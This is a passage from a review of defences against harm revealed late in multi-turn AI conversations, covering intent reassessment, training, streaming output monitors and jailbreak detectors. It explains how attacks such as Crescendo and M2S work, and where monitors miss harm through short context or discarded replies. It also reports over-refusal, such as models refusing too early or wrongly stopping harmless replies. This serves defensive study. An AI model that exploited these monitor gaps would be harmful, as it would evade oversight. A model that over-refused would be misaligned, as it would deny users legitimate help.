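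### What the model should do after judging

Suppose a user who has been planning parcel routes asks for one customer's new address and mentions that the customer changed her number after an argument. These details don't yet show whether the user intends harm. The model can ask why the user needs the address and keep planning the other stops. The user's next message might show that the request is harmless, or that it isn't.

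| Step | The user writes that she ran away from them and mustn't know they are coming | The user points to a redelivery request from her, which the model finds in the company's order file |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The user wants to find someone who fled, and her address could put her in danger | She asked for the parcel at her new address, so using it for the route serves her wishes |
| Decide | Refuse | Comply |
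| Reply | Decline to give the address or narrow down the area, and tell the user that it has stopped planning this stop | Add the address from her request to the route and continue |

The file matters in the second case because without it, the model couldn't check the user's claim to be carrying her medicine. SAFE-REDIRECT would then fit better than COMPLY or REFUSE, and the model could suggest that the pharmacy contact her and ask where she wants the delivery. The rule-based version of ShallowDefend doesn't have this option, because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable in a harmful conversation and the rule allows only one right answer. Safe completion also aims for this kind of partial help.

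ShallowDefend mainly trains a model to notice when a conversation turns harmful. Its harmful conversations become harmful at the end, but its harmless ones are ordinary throughout, so the model gets little or no practice at dropping a suspicion when new evidence shows that the user's purpose is harmless. The conversations in *Useless but Safe?*, in which users explain a harmless purpose after the model has hesitated, would be a natural addition to the training data.

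The reward also doesn't depend on when the model changes its assessment. A model could write REFUSE from the first message of an attack, before anything suggested harm, and still earn the full reward at the end. The safety tests would count this as a success, although it would be a mistake under the standard that a model should help until the harm becomes visible.

When an early reply was harmless in itself but helped an attack succeed, He and colleagues rewrote it so that it still answered the question, but more narrowly and with a warning about misuse. For example, if the user planning parcels asks which households arrived since the spring, the model might give the number of new households on each street, which is enough to plan the vans, and leave out the names. The researchers replaced openly harmful replies with a refusal or a safe alternative. They then used preference training on about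 7,000 pairs of original and rewritten replies, each with the conversation that led up to it.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks fell from 62.2% to 9.0%. (The paper gives the starting average as 58.6%, but its three figures average 62.2%.) One of the three attacks had generated the training data, which makes the result look better than it would against unfamiliar attacks. Rewriting early turns contributed little to safety, since training without those examples gave an average of 9.6%. It may have helped preserve the model's abilities, since the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 35.6% with those examples and 32.0% without. The comparison includes no harmless requests that sound harmful, so it doesn't show whether this approach avoids over-refusal.

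### Using warnings from earlier conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to recognise risk that emerges over time, both within a conversation and across several. ChatGPT can't reassess a conversation it can't see, so for risks that span conversations, a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter later. Such a note could help ChatGPT connect the delivery user's requests from separate chats. The work so far covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

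In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the increases for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the absolute rates wouldn't describe ordinary use either.

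The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to give an oddly guarded answer to an ordinary question from someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person would not see why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

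The summaries also record sensitive facts about people who may be in crisis. OpenAI writes that it keeps them for a limited time, restricts them to safety matters and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should take it into account. The announcement doesn't specify how many days OpenAI keeps the summaries or mention any way for users to read, correct or delete them. For comparison, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but the company can store copies of them for safety reasons for as long as 30 days.

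According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review conversations that automated systems have flagged, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also be notified if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI doesn't explain in either announcement whether a safety summary can trigger a review. If it can, a summary could help the woman in hiding, but it could also lead a stranger to read the private conversation of someone who wrote in anger and meant nothing by it.

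Some business customers have agreements under which the developer retains none of their data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was developing a system to detect risks across several interactions without access to sensitive customer data. An OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic instead held that security requires keeping data, and planned to retain it for 30 days for its most capable models.

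The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system is for eligible business customers and developers, so it wouldn't change anything for people who use ChatGPT on a personal plan. OpenAI planned to begin introducing it in September 2026 and to publish the technical details at the same time, so outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim when the company made it.

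### Longer conversations, new tactics and tools

ShallowDefend's training conversations have at most seven turns and fit into about 14,000 tokens, or about 1.4% of a million-token context window. He et al. normally limited attacks to five turns. OpenAI's tests use long conversations, but the company doesn't define "long". None of this shows how a model would handle a message that reveals harmful intent after a hundred turns.

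A model that writes down its decisions could have trouble in long conversations, because each assessment and decision stays in the context window. After forty ordinary messages about parcels, the context would contain forty examples of the model finding the user harmless and writing COMPLY. This repetition might lead the model to write COMPLY again when a message reveals the search. Many-shot prompts exploit the same kind of repetition, although the examples here are genuine. Software could remove the old decisions before each new turn, or training could include long harmless stretches before the harm appears. An experiment comparing the two would be useful.

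Results against new tactics are mixed. ShallowDefend did well on three sets of conversations that weren't used in its training, but attacks written by people still succeeded against the rule-trained models 25% to 42% of the time. All those tests used fixed messages, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt. *TRACE* was tested against five attacks that responded to each model's replies. They succeeded less often against it than against any other method in the comparison, but one of them, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54.0% of the time. None of the models in these experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, so the gains may be smaller in leading commercial models, which are safer to begin with.

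Reassessing intent is harder when a model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused far less often when they had tools, even though probes could still detect the harm. A model that commits to a decision in chat might go back to simply carrying out the task when it works as an agent. Requiring a decision after every tool result, before the next call, might prevent this.

ShallowDefend's rule would suit such training well because the researcher can know the right decision in advance. The test versions of the customer file described earlier could also serve as training examples. Training would reward the agent for refusing the address lookup when the court order names the user, and for completing it when the order names someone unrelated.

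## Monitoring text as it streams

A streaming monitor is separate software that checks a model's reply as it is being written and can stop it partway, even when the model fails to detect a change in the user's intent or detects it and continues. The best monitors catch most openly harmful replies within a sentence or two. It is less clear how well they handle harm that is revealed late, because they have mostly been tested on replies to requests that were harmful from the start.

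### The decision at each step

At each check, the monitor has the request *x* and the first *t* tokens of the reply. It estimates the probability that the reply is harmful and stops the reply at the first check where this estimate reaches a threshold *θ*:

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : P(\text{harmful} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) \ge \theta\,\}$$

A low threshold stops harmful replies sooner but also stops more harmless ones. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a monitor might block at the last word even if the reply is about preventing overdoses. Waiting for the rest of the sentence would avoid that mistake but let a harmful reply continue for longer.

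*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures the cost of waiting as exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the monitor acts. The same measure works for text:

$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\tau-1} h_t$$

Here *ν* is the token where the harm begins, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if token *t* is harmful and 0 if not. If a woman's address starts at token 200 and the monitor stops the reply at token 212, the user has seen up to 12 harmful tokens, which may be the whole address. A monitor that stopped every reply immediately would have zero exposure, so the measure is useful only alongside a false-alarm rate.

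A company can check a reply after every token, after every sentence or once at the end. A single check at the end has the most context, but the user must either wait for the whole reply or read it before it has been checked. Checking after every token detects harmful text soonest but requires judging unfinished phrases.

Checking text sentence by sentence is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until the monitor has cleared it, while the model writes the next one. In the paper's simulation, replies averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average reply. Running the checks while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds, the same as one check at the end, as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second.

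### How false alarms add up

If a monitor wrongly flags harmless text with probability *f* at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance that it wrongly stops a harmless reply within *n* checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A monitor that checks every token, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, could wrongly stop about 39% of harmless 500-token replies. With 50 checks per reply instead of 500, it would wrongly stop about 5%.

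Real checks are not independent, because each one reads almost the same text as the one before. As with unsafe turns in a conversation, the share of harmless replies wrongly stopped in 500 checks depends on how the errors cluster, and it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. A developer therefore has to count wrongly stopped replies directly.

One remedy is to require several flags. The Streaming Content Monitor, developed by Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) in *From Judgment to Interference*, stops a reply once it has flagged *k* tokens in total. Raising *k* increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

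Stopping a reply after a fixed number of flags works less well for long replies, because false flags add up. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, a monitor that stops at three flags would wrongly stop about 1.4% of harmless 500-token replies and 88% of harmless 5,000-token ones.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead requires two flagged tokens in a row (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this would cut wrongful stops in 500-token replies from 39% to about 0.05%. But false flags probably come in runs, which would make the second flag less useful. If each had an even chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate were still 0.1%, stopping at the first flag would end about 22% of harmless replies, and waiting for two would end about 12%.

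Smoothing makes the monitor less sensitive to any single token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a small network to the model's internal activations and give it a running memory of the evidence so far. In simplified form, the memory changes at each token by

$$s_t = (1-z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{s}_t$$

where *ŝ<sub>t</sub>* is the new evidence and *z<sub>t</sub>*, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. Training teaches the network to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and to give the last ten the same label as the whole reply. It also discourages scores that jump around or fall after rising.

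The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful replies caught, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On WildGuard, a public set of safety prompts, the version with memory but without these training rules scored 0.84 when only its verdict at the last token counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token could stop the reply. Adding the rules raised the second score to 0.83. On the same test, the rules made a simpler monitor without memory worse.

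Checking text sentence by sentence reduces false alarms because there are fewer checks. SentGuard wrongly stopped an average of 7.41% of harmless replies across five tests. If each reply had 16 independent checks, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check. At that rate, a harmless reply of 100 sentences would have a 38% chance of being cut off.

A system can also check a monitor's warning before stopping the reply. When FreoStream's fast monitor flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts an outline of the rest of the reply, reasons about it and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe. With GPT-4o as the protected model, this system wrongly blocked 7.20% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.37% for the Qwen monitor it was built on. The success rate of jailbreaks also fell, from 17.18%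 to 12.51%.

Removing the second check raised wrongful blocks to 28.71% but lowered jailbreak success slightly, to 12.03%, so the check occasionally cancels a correct alarm. The improvement against jailbreaks came from retraining the fast monitor. The model keeps writing while the second check runs, so a user could read more of a harmful reply unless the software holds the text back.

### Training a monitor on unfinished text

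A classifier trained on whole replies does badly on partial ones. When Li, Sheng and colleagues applied an ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier to replies as they grew, it wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 2% for their monitor of the same size.

They trained it on FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 requests and replies with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left out words like "the" and "of". This method takes little effort, but it marks harmless nouns in harmful sentences and could miss harm that depends on several sentences.

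Their training also links the verdict on the whole reply to the verdicts on its tokens. If *c*<sub>reply</sub> is the estimated probability that the reply is harmful, and *c*<sub>token</sub> is the highest estimate for any single token, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{reply}} + c_{\text{reply}}\,c_{\text{token}}\right)$$

Suppose the monitor scores a reply 0.9 for harm but scores no token in it above 0.2. The loss is then 1.27, and it would fall to 0.05 if one token scored 0.95. The loss therefore trains the monitor to rate at least one token as harmful whenever it rates the reply as harmful.

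The Qwen team found the start of the harm differently. It cut each harmful reply after every token and had several models continue it. A token passed the first test if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or debatable. Since models can turn a harmless opening into something harmful, a larger model also had to judge the text up to that token unsafe. The team labeled everything after the first token to pass both tests as harmful. The resulting monitors scored about two F1 points (out of 100) lower than the team's whole-reply classifiers.

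StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), uses likely continuations more directly. It estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be, so it can stop the reply before a violation appears. This could help with a delivery plan that is heading towards one woman's address, but only if the monitor can distinguish that plan from an honest one.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token labels. It applies a sparse autoencoder to a safety classifier for whole replies. The autoencoder is a network that breaks the classifier's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The method selects the features that best separate harmful from harmless samples, typically 32, and stops a reply when their weighted sum crosses a threshold.

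NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of replies, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming monitor. The lead comes entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the competitor scored 63.7. On the other two sets, the competitor did slightly better on average. The researchers chose their features using samples from public safety benchmarks, so one possible explanation is that the method adapted to how one benchmark labels harm. The paper is also inconsistent about whether they used an existing autoencoder or trained their own.

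Yu and colleagues compared monitors more directly by running several on the same five tests. They trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where harm first appears. The table gives averages over the five tests, in percent.

| Monitor | Designed to check | Harmful replies caught within one sentence | Caught within two sentences | Harmless replies wrongly stopped |
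|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences | 80.1 | 90.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | Tokens | 55.0 | 69.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | Whole replies | 69.7 | 77.9 | 18.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | Whole replies | 74.5 | 80.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | General use | 54.2 | 66.3 | 17.8 |

The whole-reply classifiers caught more harm early than the token monitor, but they stopped about twice as many harmless replies. SentGuard did better on both measures. The researchers created one of the five tests themselves, but SentGuard's average detection rate is about the same without it.

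Kelp uses computation the protected model has already done. It adds less than half a millisecond per token and has only 20 million parameters. In a test on WildGuard prompts, it cut the share of harmful replies from 16.5% to 2.0%, while the model's score for general helpfulness fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. However, Kelp needs access to the model's activations, and it worked less well when Li, Wu and colleagues trained it on replies from a different family of models.

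### Early stops and late harm

The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful replies after reading an average of only 18% of each. A monitor in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) checked replies sentence by sentence and interrupted 95.0% of the harmful ones, at a median of 7% of the way through. According to the paper, harmful answers usually commit to their content in the first sentence or two. The monitor used a threshold chosen to stop replies early rather than to limit false alarms, so the result doesn't show how often stopping this early would interrupt harmless replies.

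These figures measure how far into a reply the monitor stops it, but for harm that appears late, the distance should be measured from where the harm begins. If a reply becomes harmful in its eighth sentence, a monitor that stops it in the second has either done so by chance or reacted to the request.

Fang and colleagues checked this with 300 replies in which people had marked the first harmful token. NExT-Guard tended to stop near the marked point. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped well before it, which the researchers attribute to reliance on suspicious keywords. The harm in these replies was easy to locate, so the test favours clear-cut cases. Still, it suggests that some of the impressive early stops come from monitors reacting before anything harmful has appeared.

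The training data also contains few examples of harm that appears late. Of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful replies, only 160 answered a harmless request. A monitor trained on this data can learn to rate a reply as more likely to be harmful whenever the request looks suspicious. That would help with an openly harmful question but not with a delivery plan that looked legitimate when the model started writing.

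Monitors can also miss harm because they have too little context. The Streaming Content Monitor and Kelp were both trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and SentGuard judges the reply to a user query. If a monitor receives only the last request and the reply, the address of a woman in hiding looks like any other delivery address, because the user mentioned that she ran away in an earlier message.

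### Reading the whole conversation

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage detector for the security company Zscaler. A small language model summarizes each message as a compact list of numbers. A second network then compares these summaries in order and can also access individual words. This takes much less computation than comparing every word in the conversation with every other.

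The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The harmless half includes both ordinary chats and ones that resemble attacks, for example by becoming steadily more detailed. The jailbreaks include 903 in which a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation, and 253 in which the last message asks the model to turn a harmless discussion into something harmful.

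On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector without special training, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the detector's second stage with a simple average of the messages, the detection rate fell to 75.6%. Averaging also made the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested miss harmful requests.

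The comparison with Claude gives the new detector an advantage because the detector's training and test sets share several sources and kinds of attack, although the researchers removed overlapping conversations. But the test includes real chats, which are a harder test than the model-written chats that made a gradient-based detector look so accurate.

Even a 2.8% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 30 harmless conversations for every real attack it caught. A company might use such alarms to trigger a closer check, but it could hardly justify blocking users with so many false alarms.

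The detector also reads only the last 24 messages, counting the model's replies, and at most 256 tokens of each. In a long delivery conversation, it could miss an earlier remark that gives the user's latest request its meaning. It would also miss a harmful line at the end of a long pasted document. Hu and colleagues define how the detector could raise an alarm partway through a conversation, but they report results only for complete conversations. Running it after every message would give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

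Compressing long conversations also reduces the computation needed to check them. *M2S* showed that the user's messages from a jailbreak often work just as well when merged into one prompt. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) uses the same idea to train a safety classifier, discarding the model's replies and putting the user's messages in a list. This shrank the average test conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173.

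The results varied enormously with the classifier and the style of the list. These are the percentages of attacks detected in SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks:

| Classifier | Full conversation | List with hyphens | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 |
| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| LlamaGuard | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 |

A hyphen and a number carry almost the same information, so Qwen3Guard's 60-point difference between them suggests the method is fragile. Kim reports no false-alarm rate for the 93.8% result, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The only false-alarm figures, 1% to 2%, are for LlamaGuard on a separate set with 93 harmless conversations. The training set was also small, with 779 conversations.

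As Kim acknowledges, a monitor that discards the model's replies can miss that the model has begun to comply. In a Crescendo attack, the harmful content often appears first in those replies. The compressed version would also need to include an agent's tool results, or the court order would never reach the monitor.

### Monitors in commercial products

Companies publish less about the monitors they run on their own products. When a check flags a request, a company can do something other than end the reply. Anthropic, for example, passes possible hacking requests to an older model, but a fallback like this needs as much testing as the check. Anthropic also runs probes on tool results and measures them by how many attacks still succeed. This doesn't show how much harmful text a user might see or how many harmless tasks the probes interrupt.

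OpenAI's safety summaries give its safeguards information from earlier conversations. A monitor that reads only the current reply lacks that information. Alibaba's Qwen team has published more detail about its monitor than most companies have about theirs. In its system, the user's message goes to the model and the monitor at the same time, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt. The monitor then receives each token of the reply as the model generates it.

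### When the input is still arriving

All these monitors are designed for requests that are complete before the reply begins. With live speech, video or a document that arrives in pieces, a model may start answering while the input is still arriving. When it writes reply token *t*, it has received *φ(t)* input tokens. If the sentence that reveals harmful intent ends at input token *m*, the model writes every reply token *t* for which *φ(t)* < *m* before it has received the whole sentence.

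Suppose a user asks a voice assistant for a customer's address, and the assistant starts to answer while the user is still talking. Ten seconds later, the user adds, "She mustn't know I'm coming." At 150 words a minute, the assistant has already spoken 25 words, more than enough for an address. A better detector could not have prevented the disclosure if nothing the user had said by then revealed their intent. The assistant would have had to wait, perhaps by withholding personal details until the user finished speaking.

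A monitor for live input also has to reassess the reply whenever more input arrives, even if the reply hasn't changed. The text monitors described here are not designed for this. Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies the user's message only once, at the end-of-message marker. FreoStream predicts how the reply will continue, but not how the request will continue.

Speech also lacks the punctuation that SentGuard uses to divide text. Yu and colleagues tested only text and note that harmful content in audio may unfold without clear sentence boundaries. In video, the evidence may appear on screen without anyone mentioning it.

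*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* reports that changing a video generator's instructions after it has produced a harmful segment doesn't remove the harm, because the segment stays in the generator's memory and pulls later segments towards it. An assistant that changes course when harmful intent appears late may have a similar problem, because information it has already given, such as an address, remains in its context.

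Direct tests of live input are scarce, and none of the monitor studies described here examines what happens when a user's speech, a video feed or an incoming document turns harmful while the model is already answering. A researcher could play the same recording to an assistant both complete and live, with the revealing sentence arriving before, during or after the reply. A harmless version would end with the customer expecting the visit. The results should separate what the assistant disclosed before the revealing sentence from what it disclosed afterwards, because only the later disclosures reflect a failure to notice or to stop.
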